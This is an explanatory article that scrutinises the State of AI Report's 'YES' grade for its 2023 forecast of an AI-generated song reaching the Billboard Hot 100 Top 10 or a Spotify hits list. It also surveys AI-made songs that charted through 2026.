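# The State of AI Report's 2023 forecast of an AI-generated song in the Billboard Top 10

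## What the forecast said and what would have made it true

The State of AI Report is an annual survey of AI research, industry, politics and safety. Nathan Benaich, an investor at Air Street Capital, has published it since 2018, in earlier years with a fellow investor, Ian Hogarth. Each edition contains about ten predictions for the coming year, which Benaich's team grades a year later. In the October 2023 edition, the team predicted that an AI-generated song would become one of the biggest hits in the United States or on Spotify. In 2024 they graded this prediction "YES". Their grade does not settle whether such a hit happened, because that depends on exactly what they predicted.

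Benaich (2023) introduced the edition on 12 October 2023 in *State of AI Report 2023*. The song forecast is a single sentence that begins "An AI-generated song breaks into the Billboard Hot 100 Top 10" and ends with an alternative, "or the Spotify Top Hits 2024". *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), a State of AI Report page that collects the team's forecasts since 2018 with their grades, gives this wording. Perrigo (2023) printed the same words in Time when the edition came out, in *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year*, so nobody has edited them since. The team did broaden another forecast from the same list, though. By the time of grading, a prediction about a large AI company and a chip firm had become "acquires or builds".

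The team grades each forecast as a hit, partial or miss. Since 2018 it has graded 69 forecasts and counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, which is 48% correct, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit. Some forecasts are easy to grade. In 2021 the team predicted that ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips, would reach a market value of $500 billion. A year later the figure was about $165 billion, so the forecast was a miss. Others require judgement, and the team has sometimes been generous. It also predicted in 2021 that small hybrid models would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and scored this a hit after a Google model reached 89.53% against the record of 90.88%. The song forecast also needs a good deal of judgement, although a chart position looks easy to check.

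Benaich listed music generation among the fields that had advanced in 2023. AI music was a novelty that autumn, and its one famous example was "Heart on My Sleeve", which used voice clones (synthetic vocals that imitate particular singers) of Drake and The Weeknd. The song drew 600,000 Spotify streams in April 2023 before it disappeared from the service, according to the background notes to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a new song with AI-generated vocals be streamed over 10 million* (2023).

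### What a Top 10 place takes

The Billboard Hot 100 is the main weekly song chart in the United States. It covers all genres and combines data on streams, radio play and sales. Sales include downloads and physical singles such as vinyl. The radio figure comes from stations in 140 markets and reflects both how often they played a song and how many people heard it, according to *how does the Hot 100 even work?* by the newsletter writer trackten. Billboard does not publish how it weights streams, radio play and sales, so outsiders cannot calculate a song's position from its raw figures.

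Since 2018, a stream from a paying subscriber has counted for more on the Hot 100 than one from a free service with advertisements. Music Business Worldwide's *Billboard just made ‘free’ streams worth more on its US charts* (2025) reported that one paid stream would count as much as 2.5 free ones from the chart dated 17 January 2026, and that YouTube, which wanted every stream to count equally, would stop supplying data to Billboard after 16 January 2026. YouTube plays had counted towards the Hot 100 since 2013, so a song that spread mainly through YouTube had a better chance during the forecast window, roughly October 2023 to October 2024, than it would have now.

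Recent charts give a rough idea of the numbers a Top 10 song needs. From 21 to 27 November 2025, Taylor Swift's "The Fate of Ophelia" held No. 1 with 21.6 million streams, 62.1 million radio impressions and 25,000 sales, all in the US, according to CFJC Today's *Taylor Swift’s “The Fate of Ophelia” Claims Eighth Week At No. 1* (2025). A week earlier, Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You" took No. 8 with 15.7 million streams, WDEF reported. A song can reach the Top 10 with little radio play if it has enough streams. "Stateside", by PinkPantheress with Zara Larsson, rose to No. 7 in March 2026 with 18.7 million streams and a radio audience of 2.6 million, according to CFJC Today's *Bruno Mars Dominates Billboard Hot 100* (2026). Songs with fewer streams can rank much lower. On the chart dated 15 November 2025, Carey's song had 9.9 million streams and no place on the radio chart,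 and Weverse Magazine put it at No. 31.

A song without much radio play probably needs more than 15 million American streams in a single week to reach the Top 10. This is a rough estimate from a handful of songs in the winter of 2025–26, and the threshold varies with the competition. Fifteen million is about 25 times the total number of streams "Heart on My Sleeve" received during its short time on Spotify.

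A specialist chart is far easier to top than the Hot 100. Billboard also publishes charts for single genres and charts that rank songs by sales, streams or airplay alone, according to an overview in The Washington Times. Country Digital Song Sales counts only downloads of country songs. In November 2025 an AI-generated track, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, reached No. 1 there with about 3,000 downloads in a week, a figure given in the notes to Manifold's *Will a fully AI-generated song reach Billboard Top 10 by 2027?* Swift's song sold eight times as many copies later that month, and sales were only one of its three sources of points, so a few thousand downloads can't do much for a song on the Hot 100.

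New songs in 2023 and 2024 also had to displace long-running hits. Until October 2025, Billboard removed an old song only if it fell below No. 25 after 52 weeks or below No. 50 after 20 weeks, so a hit could stay in the Top 10 indefinitely. Teddy Swims' "Lose Control" spent 112 weeks on the chart and was still at No. 6 shortly before the rules changed, as NPR's Stephen Thompson wrote in Michigan Public's *After months of the same songs on the Hot 100*. Billboard now removes a song if it falls below No. 10 after a year or below No. 5 after 78 weeks, which makes the Top 10 slightly more open than it was when Benaich's team made the prediction.

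### The Spotify alternative

The second half of the forecast is harder to interpret because Spotify seems to have published no official list called exactly "Spotify Top Hits 2024". The team's one-line reason for its grade does not identify a list. Several lists come close, but they differ enough that the choice among them changes what the forecast means.

One candidate is the ranking of the year's most-streamed songs, which Spotify releases each December. Sabrina Carpenter's "Espresso" led the 2024 ranking with over 1.6 billion streams, according to ABC News' *Spotify Wrapped 2024 is here* (2024). If the team meant this list, the Spotify condition was at least as hard to meet as the Billboard one, since a song would have needed to stay popular for months rather than a week. Another candidate is "Editors' Picks: Best Songs of 2024", a set of 85 songs. Spotify's stated criteria for it were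 songwriting, musicality, cultural impact and distinctiveness, not popularity. A place there would have shown that a few Spotify editors admired an AI-generated song, but not that it was a hit in the usual sense.

"Top Hits 2024" could also refer to a playlist. Spotify runs one called Today's Top Hits, with no year in the name, and Spotify (2024) promoted one called Summer Hits 2024. Smaller playlists can use the phrase too. Is It Good Playlist's *Global Top Hits 2024* (2024) tracked one with 4,765 followers. If a playlist like that counted, the forecast would be close to worthless, because whoever runs a small playlist can add any song.

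Today's Top Hits may be the most likely guess, since its name is the closest to a familiar Spotify product. A list of the hits of 2024 also could not be final until the year was over, but the team graded its forecast in October.

### What the wording left open

Even on the Billboard side, where the target is clear, the forecast does not specify how much of the song AI has to make. Writers on the subject usually distinguish an AI-generated song, a recording whose vocals and music come mainly from a generative model, from an AI-assisted song, which people mainly made while using AI for part of the work, such as cleaning up an old vocal. Some songs are hard to place in either category. Someone may write and sing a song and then have software replace their voice with a clone of a famous one, or have a model write the lyrics and melody and then hire a band. *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record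 Is Human* (2026), a guest post on Hypebot, objects that even the labelling and chart rules of 2026 cover only the recording and ignore AI's part in the writing.

One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, considering a similar question about an AI-created song, gave estimates ranging from about 80% down to 5% depending on what counted as AI-created. The reader was unsure whether the question would cover a song that people composed and an AI sang, or one whose maker had generated thousands of instrument loops and kept a couple.

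The forecast also has no start date. The natural reading excludes anything before 12 October 2023, because Perrigo presented the list as predictions for the year ahead and "breaks into" is an odd way to describe something that has already happened. The missing date became important when the team gave "Heart on My Sleeve", from April 2023, as part of its reason for the "YES". The end date is unclear too, since the next edition was due in October 2024 but "2024" in the name of the Spotify list suggests the calendar year.

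Other forecasters had already shown how to close such gaps. In June 2023, four months before the State of AI forecast, the forecasting platform INFER (now the RAND Forecasting Initiative) asked whether a new song with AI-generated vocals would pass 10 million Spotify streams before June 2024. The song had to date from 2023 or later, and AI had to generate or perform the main vocals or be credited as a performer or artist. Human vocals run through an AI filter counted, but songs written by AI and sung by people did not. In August INFER added that only streams on Spotify would count.

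INFER's question was still hard to judge. INFER resolved it as "yes" in September 2023 on "Welcome to My World", by the K-pop group Aespa with a guest called Naevis. Spotify credits Naevis as an artist, and both the group's members and its label had described Naevis as an AI artist with a newly created voice. The song had more than 26 million streams by then, well over the threshold, but INFER's staff delayed the result while they consulted others and looked into how the song was made, and they apologised for the delay. The final crowd forecast, from 117 participants, was only 71% for "yes". Some of the remaining doubt was presumably about what counted as AI rather than the number of streams.

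The result was fair under INFER's criteria, because a credit for an AI performer was enough. But Aespa are human singers, and a credited AI guest does not show that a model made most of the record, so the same song might well have failed under a stricter definition.

Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, requires in its Top 10 question that the song come entirely from AI, with no human singing, songwriting or production. By Manifold's account, most AI music that has charted involved some human contribution, so very little of it could qualify. A voice clone singing a song that a person wrote would meet INFER's definition but not this one. Manifold's *AI-generated song in Billboard Top 100 by end of 2025?* falls between these two definitions. It required AI to generate or "significantly" assist at least half of the melody, lyrics, instrumentation or vocals, in a song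 that charted between 1 January and 31 December 2025. The dates are clear, but there is no agreed way to measure 50% of a song, and "significantly assisted" allows many AI-assisted songs to qualify.

Metaculus' *Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20* concerns the Hot 100 before 2027 and sets an easier target than the Top 10. On 6 August 2026, after AI music had improved a great deal, its 911 forecasters put the chance at 26%. Two days earlier, Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) had reported what appeared to be the first AI-generated song to enter the Hot 100.

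On 24 March 2026, Manifold's question about a fully AI-generated Top 10 song stood at 9% for the first half of 2026, 23% for the second half, and 34% for each half of 2027. These figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for the possibility that no such song reaches the Top 10 by the end of 2027, as one trader complained. The description also sets a deadline of 31 December 2026, a year before the last option ends. At best, the figures indicate when a handful of traders expected such a song if one came by the end of 2027, but not how likely that was.

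Improve the News Foundation's *Will an AI-Generated Song Chart on the Billboard Hot 100 Before 2027?* collected more usable odds on two related questions. On 14 May 2026, traders on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, gave a 45.4% chance that an AI-generated song would appear anywhere on the Hot 100 that year. On 1 June, Manifold gave a 13% chance that one would reach No. 1 before 2027.

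## The "YES" grade and the songs behind it

Benaich and Alex Chalmers, a colleague at Air Street Capital, graded the song forecast "YES" in the next *State of AI Report*, published on 10 October 2024 (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024). To justify the grade, they wrote that this "had already happened last year" with "Heart on My Sleeve", and that an AI-generated song had reached "#27 in Germany" and spent several days in the Top 50. They did not name the song that reached #27 or the chart it was on, and they gave no Billboard position for either song.

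State of AI Report still counts the forecast as correct on its online scorecard, which now includes the verdicts from the 2026 edition. The reason there is shorter: "'Heart on My Sleeve' already did this", followed by the German chart position. "This" can only mean reaching the Hot 100 Top 10 or the Spotify list, so the claim is stronger than it looks.

### "Heart on My Sleeve"

Ghostwriter, an anonymous songwriter and producer, uploaded "Heart on My Sleeve" to Spotify, Apple Music and other services on 4 April 2023. Hardly anyone played it until he posted a one-minute clip on TikTok on Saturday 15 April. According to figures from the data company Luminate in a Billboard article that Radio X republished, the song had about 2,000 American streams on the Friday, 362,000 on the Saturday, 407,000 on the Sunday and 652,000 on the Monday. By Monday evening most streaming services had removed it.

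Drake and The Weeknd had no part in the recording. Universal Music Group, which represents both, said that songs like this violate copyright law and its agreements with the streaming services, but a spokesperson would not say whether the company had formally asked anyone to remove the song. YouTube said it had received a valid removal request over a copyrighted sample in the track. The sample was presumably easier to object to than the imitated voices, because the law on those was unsettled.

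The usual figure for the song's audience, over 600,000 streams, covers only Spotify and appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Fake AI-generated Drake/the Weeknd song pulled from streaming services* (2023). Luminate counted 1,423,000 streams in the US over the four days and 2,125,000 worldwide. Billboard estimated the worldwide total was worth about $9,400 in royalties, which the services might never have paid out.

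Many listeners thought a computer had written the song. Ghostwriter denied this in his first in-person interview, a Billboard cover story that Radio X (2023) also carried: "It is definitely my songwriting, my production and my voice." He recorded the vocals himself and then used AI voice models to make them sound like Drake and The Weeknd, according to MusicRadar's *Ghostwriter, the artist behind the viral AI 'fake Drake' song, speaks out*. These models keep a performance's words, tune and timing but replace the character of the voice.

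That makes "Heart on My Sleeve" a doubtful example of an AI-generated song. It would have met INFER's June 2023 definition, which accepted human vocals run through an AI filter. Ghostwriter's manager also said they had always labelled their songs as AI. But under the more common definition, it is an AI-assisted song with two voice clones.

The same issue came up when Ghostwriter entered the song for two Grammy Awards, Best Rap Song and Song of the Year. Relevant reported that the Recording Academy, which runs the awards, accepts only human creators and can reject a work if the human contribution is trivial. In early September 2023 its chief executive, Harvey Mason Jr., told The New York Times that the song was "absolutely eligible because it was written by a human". A few days later he said it was not eligible because, although a person had written it, "the vocals were not legally obtained"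 and the label had not cleared them, according to The Fader's *Recording Academy CEO says deepfaked Drake/The Weeknd song is not eligible* (2023).

On the day of Mason's second statement, Ghostwriter quietly uploaded a new version without the AI voices, just before the deadline. An Academy representative later confirmed to Billboard that the song would be on the ballot. Mason had changed his mind about whether the voices were acceptable, but he said in both statements that a human had written the song.

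### Did it chart?

There is no sign that "Heart on My Sleeve" ever entered the Hot 100. Billboard's April article described it as "a hit — or could have been one" before that week's chart was out. The October cover story is better evidence, because it covers the song's release, removal and Grammy entry at length but gives no chart position, and Billboard would almost certainly have mentioned a Top 10 hit. If "Rubberz" was the first AI-generated song on the Hot 100, as Stereogum reported in August 2026, no such song reached the Top 10 in 2023.

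The streaming figures also make a Top 10 place very unlikely. The Hot 100 counts streams from Friday to Thursday, so the song's four busy days all fell in one chart week. Its 1.4 million American streams were about a tenth of the roughly 15 million that a song with little radio play seems to need.

Even without the removal, the song would probably have fallen short that week. It would have finished with about 3.4 million streams if it had stayed at Monday's level until Thursday, or about 6.8 million if it had kept growing by 60% a day, as it did from Sunday to Monday. A second week of growth might have taken it into the Top 10, so Billboard's "could have been" is fair, but the forecast was that a song would get there. Drake's "Search & Rescue", an ordinary single, entered the Hot 100 at No. 2 that Monday.

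The date is also a problem. Benaich and Chalmers described their predictions as "What we believe will happen in the next 12 months", but "Heart on My Sleeve" was released and taken down six months before they published the forecast. Even if the song had reached the Top 10 by then, they should have withdrawn the prediction or left it ungraded.

The Spotify alternative doesn't support the "YES" grade. The song came off Spotify in April 2023, so it was unlikely to make any list of 2024's hits. The version that Ghostwriter uploaded in September had no AI voices, so even a huge hit with that recording would have been irrelevant to the forecast.

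### The song that charted in Germany

The second song is almost certainly "Verknallt in einen Talahon" ("In Love with a Talahon") by Butterbro, the stage name of Josua Waghubinger. It is a parody of schlager, a sentimental style of German pop. "Talahon" is slang for a macho young man, usually from an immigrant family. *AI-generated parody song about immigrants storms into German Top 50* (Oltermann and Cole, 2024) reported that AI had generated all of the music, vocals and artwork, and that many of the lyrics drew on racial stereotypes. Waghubinger said he wanted to mock macho behaviour without discriminating against anyone.

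He made the track with Udio, a program that generates complete recordings, including singing, from written instructions. No person sang or played on it, so it is a much clearer case of an AI-generated song than "Heart on My Sleeve". MusicRadar's *The first ever AI-generated track to hit the charts has landed* called the track the first completely AI-generated song to chart in Germany.

On the official German singles chart, a weekly Top 100, the song entered at No. 48 on 15 August 2024, fell to No. 83 a week later and then dropped out, according to Guinness World Records' *First fully AI-generated track to enter a national music chart*. It also spent seven days at No. 3 on Spotify's global viral chart. A song can rank high on a viral chart because it is spreading quickly, even if many others have far more listeners.

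The No. 27 in the team's explanation matches neither of these and was probably the song's peak on Spotify's daily chart for Germany, though the exact number is hard to confirm. It can't come from the official chart, where the song peaked at No. 48 and spent only one week in the top half. "Several days in the Top 50" also fits a daily chart much better than a weekly one. The OECD's *AI-Generated Song with Racist Lyrics Sparks Controversy in Germany* (2024), an entry in its database of AI incidents, confirms that the song reached Spotify's top 50 in Germany, by which time it had over 4.1 million streams.

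The song came out on 23 July 2024, well inside the forecast window, and it was AI-generated on almost any definition. But it charted in Germany, while the Billboard half of the forecast was about the US chart. Germany is the world's fourth-largest music market, so reaching No. 48 there was an achievement for a song that one person made with a generator. That position is very little evidence of how close the song came to the American Top 10, since a song can be popular in Germany and almost unknown in the US, especially if the joke depends on German slang.

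The best case for the "YES" relies on the Spotify half of the forecast. The team named no country in that half, so a generous reader could take "Spotify Top Hits 2024" to cover any of Spotify's main popularity charts, including Germany's daily chart. Under that reading, Butterbro's song would count.

Counting a daily national chart stretches the wording a long way, though, because "Top Hits 2024" sounds like a playlist or a list for the whole year. It would also make the two halves of the forecast very unequal, since a few days at the lower end of a German chart would count as much as a Top 10 hit in the US. If the team meant Spotify's ranking of the year's most-streamed songs, Butterbro's song did not come close to making it. Guinness World Records counted 7.52 million Spotify streams for the song by 28 September 2024, less than half a percent of the streams "Espresso" received that year.

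The two reasons don't justify the "YES" grade even together, because the forecast needed one song that met all the conditions. "Heart on My Sleeve" was famous in the US, but it came too early, had no known place on the chart and was mostly human work. "Verknallt in einen Talahon" came at the right time and was AI-generated, but it charted in Germany.

### Other candidates from the forecast window

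The Beatles' "Now and Then" came closer to fulfilling the forecast than either of them in every respect except its use of AI. It entered the Hot 100 at No. 7 on the chart dated 18 November 2023, about five weeks after the forecast, as Billboard reported on the Radio X (2023) website. It was the band's 35th Top 10 song and its first since 1996. In its first full week it had 11 million American streams, 73,000 sales and a radio reach of 2.1 million, according to American Songwriter's *The Beatles' "Now and Then" Is Now a Top 10 Hit*. Strong sales evidently made up for fairly modest streaming.

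John Lennon recorded the song as a demo in 1977. The other Beatles tried to finish it in the 1990s and gave up. For the 2023 release, new software extracted Lennon's voice from the tape. Paul McCartney and Ringo Starr then completed the song with others, using guitar parts George Harrison had recorded during the earlier attempt.

The software separated Lennon's voice from the other sounds on the recording. Such a program estimates which parts of the signal belong to the singer and removes the rest, so a perfect result would match what a microphone would have picked up from Lennon alone. The words, the melody and the voice all existed in 1977. Udio, by contrast, generates a performance that nobody gave, and a voice clone produces the sound of a singer who wasn't there. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because separation software may have to guess at details that other sounds have covered,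 but its purpose is still to recover a human performance.

So "Now and Then" is an AI-assisted song. Guinness World Records also treats it as an existing record that AI helped to complete, and contrasts it with Butterbro's song. Benaich and Chalmers did not cite "Now and Then" either. If the forecast had been about a song "made with AI", they could have cited it as clear fulfillment of the forecast, with the right chart, country and timing.

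Other songs from the period used more AI generation but had weaker claims to a place on the chart. In April 2024 Drake released "Taylor Made Freestyle", which used AI-generated imitations of Tupac Shakur's and Snoop Dogg's voices, and took it down after Shakur's estate objected. The rest of the song was Drake's own work, so, as with "Heart on My Sleeve", it was unclear whether it counted as AI-generated.

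"BBL Drizzy" was closer to an AI-generated song. Fortune (2024) reported that the comedian Willonius Hatcher wrote the lyrics and used Udio to turn them into a vintage soul recording. Hatcher said that making it the traditional way would have required a singer, a band and a studio, so the AI did much of the work on the original. Sexyy Red and Drake later used a sample of it in a song, but there the AI supplied only the sample behind two human rappers, which is a weak basis for counting the whole song as AI-generated.

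Ghostwriter released "Whiplash", which imitated Travis Scott and 21 Savage, on TikTok in September 2023. His manager told Billboard that they would not put another song on streaming services without the artists' agreement. Without streams or sales, a song like "Whiplash" had little chance of reaching the Hot 100.

### The team's rules and what another grade would change

The State of AI Report team openly grades its own predictions. According to its page on forecast accuracy, each prediction should name an event, a threshold and a deadline, and every grade comes with a one-line reason. The team promises never to revise a verdict quietly. It acknowledges that grading involves judgement and tells readers who find a grade generous that "the evidence to disagree is on the page". Benaich (2024), in *State of AI Report 2024*, also asked readers for their views on the predictions.

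Giving a one-line explanation is better practice than most forecasters manage, and it lets readers check the song grade. But the explanation is only useful if it is accurate. Readers have to find out for themselves which German song the team meant and which chart had it at No. 27, and nobody has given a Billboard position for "Heart on My Sleeve". The grade is therefore doubtful, even though it is a full hit and not one of the partials the team warns readers to be suspicious of.

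The German song fits the report's own definition of a partial fairly well: a forecast that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition", for example because the right event happened "at the wrong size". An AI-generated song did enter a major national chart within the year, but not the chart or position the team had named.

A partial would also match how the team graded other forecasts. In the same 2024 scorecard, it gave a partial to the prediction that the authorities would investigate a generative AI media company over the US election, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time." In 2026, it again gave itself a partial for predicting that an AI-driven attack would trigger an emergency debate at NATO or the United Nations, because AI risks had reached the Security Council, though not as a result of such an attack. No song met either condition as written, so a miss is the more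 literal grade and a hit is hard to justify, though a partial is defensible.

Changing the grade would matter more for the 2023 forecasts than for the overall record. The team scored that year's ten predictions as five hits, two partials and three misses, or six points out of ten if each partial counts as half a point. Regrading the song forecast as a partial would lower the total to five and a half, and regrading it as a miss would lower it to five. Across all 69 graded forecasts, either change would reduce the number of full hits from 33 to 32.

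| Grade for the song forecast | 2023 forecasts, with half credit | All forecasts, full hits only | All forecasts, with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit (the published grade) | 60% | 48% | 57% |
| Partial | 55% | 46% | 57% |
| Miss | 50% | 46% | 56% |

The effect is largest in the team's breakdown by topic. In its July 2026 analysis of the forecasts made from 2018 to 2024, the team graded only three about media. It counted two as hits, including the song, so media scored 67%. If the song were counted as a miss, the score would be 33%, lower than any of the three topics the team calls its weak spots: geopolitics (38%), investment (38%) and hardware (44%). Three forecasts are far too few to show how well the team predicts media.

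## How far AI-made songs have climbed since 2025

When Benaich's team graded the song forecast in October 2024, the best-known chart success for a fully AI-generated song was reaching No. 48 in Germany. Similar songs began to appear on Billboard's charts in the second half of 2025, at first only on specialist charts. One entered the Hot 100 in the summer of 2026 and rose to No. 58. In November 2026, another reached No. 1 on South Korea's largest music streaming service. As of early December 2026, there are no reports of an AI-generated song reaching the Hot 100's top 10.

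The table lists the main cases. Suno and Treblo are programs that, like Udio, can generate a whole recording, including the singing.

| Song and act | Tool | Human contribution | Chart | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How Was I Supposed to Know?", Xania Monet | Suno | Lyrics | R&B Digital Song Sales | 1 (2025) |
| | | | Hot R&B Songs | 20 (2025) |
| | | | Adult R&B Airplay | 30 (2025) |
| "Let Go, Let God", Xania Monet | Suno | Lyrics | Hot Gospel Songs | 3 (2025) |
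| "Walk My Walk", Breaking Rust | Not public | Not public | Country Digital Song Sales | 1 (2025) |
| "Rubberz", Fenix Flexin | Very likely Treblo | Disputed, perhaps some of the vocals | Billboard Hot 100 | 58 (2026) |
| "The Adult I Dreamed Of", MEOMURU | Suno | Lyrics, planning and editing | Melon Top 100, South Korea | 1 (2026) |

### Xania Monet

Xania Monet is a fictional R&B and gospel singer. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a songwriter from Mississippi, writes the lyrics, and Suno generates the voice and music. Jones told CBS Mornings that "Xania is an extension of me" (Moderelli, *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart*, 2025). The singer Kehlani objected that Jones was doing none of the work. The songs are AI-generated by the usual definition because a model produced the vocals and music, but they would fail Manifold's stricter test because Jones writes the lyrics.

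Monet's highest position on a chart that combines several kinds of data was No. 3 on Hot Gospel Songs, with "Let Go, Let God". "How Was I Supposed to Know?" reached No. 20 on Hot R&B Songs, according to VICE. It also topped R&B Digital Song Sales in September 2025, but in the same week it was only No. 22 on the sales chart for all genres. It never entered the Hot 100.

The radio result is more interesting, although the song entered Adult R&B Airplay at only No. 30, on the chart dated 1 November 2025. Monet became the first AI act known to have reached a Billboard radio chart. A few thousand fans can push a song up a sales chart, but a song reaches a radio chart only if stations decide to play it. Adult R&B is just one format, though, and the Hot 100 counts airplay across all of them.

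Monet's streams were also well short of Top 10 level. Her whole catalogue had drawn more than 44 million American streams over several months by early November, according to Billboard figures in 92Q's *AI Artist Makes Billboard History & Sparks Debate About R&B's Future*. A single song near the bottom of the Top 10 might get that many in three weeks.

Hallwood Media, a record company run by a former president of Geffen Records, signed Xania Monet in September 2025 in a deal reportedly worth $3 million. RNZ's *Xania Monet is the first AI-powered artist to debut on a Billboard* quotes an interview in which her manager, Romel Murphy, said that AI "doesn't replace the artist".

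Other AI acts were charting by then. Billboard counted at least six AI or AI-assisted acts on its charts within a few months and said the true number could be higher, because it had become hard to tell who was using AI and how much. Mixmag Asia reported that one of the six, Enlly Blue, reached No. 15 on the Rock Digital Song Sales chart in October.

### "Walk My Walk" and the price of a No. 1

Much less is known about Breaking Rust, the country act behind "Walk My Walk". Spotify's credits name Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor as its creator, according to CFJC Today's *AI Country Song Hits Number One On Billboard Chart* (2025). Moderelli found the same name on a project called Defbeatsai, but nothing else. Neither the program that made the song nor the author of its lyrics seems to be public. But Billboard told ABC News it knew the track was AI-generated.

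The song reached No. 1 on Country Digital Song Sales for the week of 8 November 2025 with roughly 3,000 downloads, or about 2,500 according to the music blog Neon Music. Taste of Country remarked that anyone with a small line of credit could do the same.

A few thousand sales can put a song near the top of this chart. In January 2024 Tim McGraw's 2004 hit "Live Like You Were Dying" re-entered at No. 3 with 3,000 sales, helped by a 69-cent price on iTunes. Sales were up 1,547%, according to Billboard's *Country Update* (2024), so it had sold about 180 copies the week before. At 69 cents each, 3,000 copies cost $2,070. Buying "Walk My Walk" in bulk would also have been cheap, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

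According to the same issue of Billboard's bulletin, "I Remember Everything", by Zach Bryan and Kacey Musgraves, was No. 1 that week on Hot Country Songs, the genre's main chart. It sold 4,000 downloads, hardly more than McGraw's song, but it also had 21.5 million American streams. Downloads are now such a small part of the market that a song can lead the sales chart with almost no wider popularity.

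Good Morning America reported that "Walk My Walk" passed 3 million Spotify streams in less than a month. That is about a fifth of the American streams that a Top 10 song with little airplay seems to need in one week. *Three AI-generated songs top Spotify and Billboard charts* (Down, 2025) reports that Breaking Rust also topped Spotify's Viral 50 in the US with this song and another, "Livin' on Borrowed Time". As with Butterbro's song in Germany, this was a sign of how fast the songs were spreading. Neon Music, citing Time, noted that "Walk My Walk" was missing from the ordinary streaming charts.

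Many people nonetheless treated the No. 1 as a milestone. Josh Antonuccio, who directs the School of Media Arts and Studies at Ohio University, said that an AI-generated artist at the top of any Billboard chart "feels significant". Semancik (2025), who quoted him in *Your new favorite band may be AI*, added that a place on the Hot 100 would have been more remarkable. Monet had already topped the R&B sales chart about seven weeks earlier, so this was not the first such No. 1.

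Country musicians were worried all the same. Breaking Rust and a second fictional singer, Cain Walker, both made the top 10 of Country Digital Song Sales that November, according to Billboard's *Country Update* (2025). Songwriters in Nashville were already using Suno, mostly for demos, and had an informal rule against selling the results. One of them, Tyler Rich, said he couldn't imagine AI writing a song that would get played on the radio. Monet had already been played on R&B radio, although Jones wrote the lyrics.

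AI acts still reached No. 1 most easily on sales charts. In April 2026 IngaRose, another Suno act with no human singer, briefly led the American and global iTunes charts with "Celebrate Me". The iTunes chart covers purchases from only one store, so it is an even weaker guide to the Hot 100 than Billboard's sales charts.

### "Rubberz"

"Rubberz", the song that did reach the Hot 100, came from Fenix Flexin, an established rapper who said he had made it himself. He is a founding member of the Los Angeles rap group Shoreline Mafia. He released the song on 5 June 2026, with Purps on the Beat as producer, according to XXL's *Fenix Flexin's Viral Song 'Rubberz' Has People Convinced It's AI*. The song is 1980s-style synth-pop, and the voice sounds vaguely British and nothing like a Los Angeles rapper.

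Fenix Flexin shared clips of "Rubberz" before its release, and some listeners already suspected that it was AI-generated. After he performed it for On The Radar, an online music show, one commenter asked for "a REAL live performance" as proof that the voice was his. A week after the release, Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026) reported that he and Purps had denied the accusation. For about two months, the rapper maintained that he had improvised the song in the studio.

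In late July the hip-hop producer Medasin posted a detailed argument that "Rubberz" came entirely from Treblo, a program formerly called Sonauto AI. Stereogum described his three kinds of evidence. He used Treblo to produce vocals in the same style, which shows only that the program could have made the song. He also found that Treblo kept generating phrases and themes from the lyrics of "Rubberz", which is harder to explain as a coincidence. The most direct evidence was an audio clip of the song with "Sonauto" in its filename.

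Fenix Flexin answered with a video of the song's stems, the separate tracks for voice, drums and other parts that producers normally have if they built a song themselves. But stems are now weak proof, because Medasin showed that software can split any finished recording into such tracks, much as a program isolated John Lennon's voice on an old tape. Fenix Flexin eventually deleted the video.

On 3 August, Treblo released a tool for detecting songs made with its own program. Stereogum uploaded the SoundCloud version of "Rubberz" and got the result "Very likely Treblo". The company says the tool wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 songs made without Treblo. If that figure is anywhere near right, a false alarm is very unlikely here, because Stereogum tested a single song that people already suspected for other reasons.

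Treblo's co-founder, Ryan Tremblay, also seemed to confirm that the song was made with the company's software, and called its popularity exciting. His statement adds little to the other evidence because a hit is good publicity for Treblo.

By 7 August Fenix Flexin had changed his account. He told a fan on Instagram that he "never said I didn't use AI", only that it "had nun to do with the recording process", as Catlin reported in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With* (2026). The first claim is hard to reconcile with his earlier denials. The second could mean that somebody else used Treblo, or that he recorded his own vocals over a track it had generated. He added that he had not known what the app was until he and others mixed the song and people started commenting. He also defended AI as a tool and told people to keep up with the times.

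Medasin also thought Fenix Flexin sang on the record, layering his own voice over Treblo's output to make the song look real. The two men disagree about what the singing proves. Treblo's detector doesn't show how much Fenix Flexin contributed, because it only indicates whether the program made the song.

"Rubberz" is probably an AI-generated song, since the best explanation of this evidence is that Treblo made most of the music and the lead vocal. The case is less clear than for Butterbro's song, whose maker openly described how he made it. Someone who believes Fenix Flexin's final account could reasonably call "Rubberz" AI-assisted.

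### The highest place on the Hot 100

"Rubberz" had risen to No. 58 by 4 August 2026. Defector also gave No. 58 as its peak, and no later report mentions a higher position. The song was a hit by ordinary standards, but it was still 48 places short of the Top 10 almost two years after the forecast window had closed.

"Rubberz" probably got there with fewer than the 10 million weekly American streams that put Mariah Carey's Christmas song at No. 31. The comparison is rough, because competition differs between summer and winter and "Rubberz" may have had some airplay. Even so, "Rubberz" would probably have needed at least 50% more streams to enter the Top 10.

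Stereogum and Defector both called "Rubberz", which reached No. 58, the first AI song on the Hot 100. A broadcast five months earlier, in March 2026, had mentioned AI artists on the "Billboard top 100 charts", but this was most likely a loose description of genre charts. On Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts*, for example, a Billboard reporter described Monet's songs as climbing "our gospel charts", and MusicRadar's *Even Better Than The Real Thing?* distinguished Monet's charts from the Hot 100. Neither Monet's biggest song nor "Walk My Walk" appears to have entered the Hot 100.

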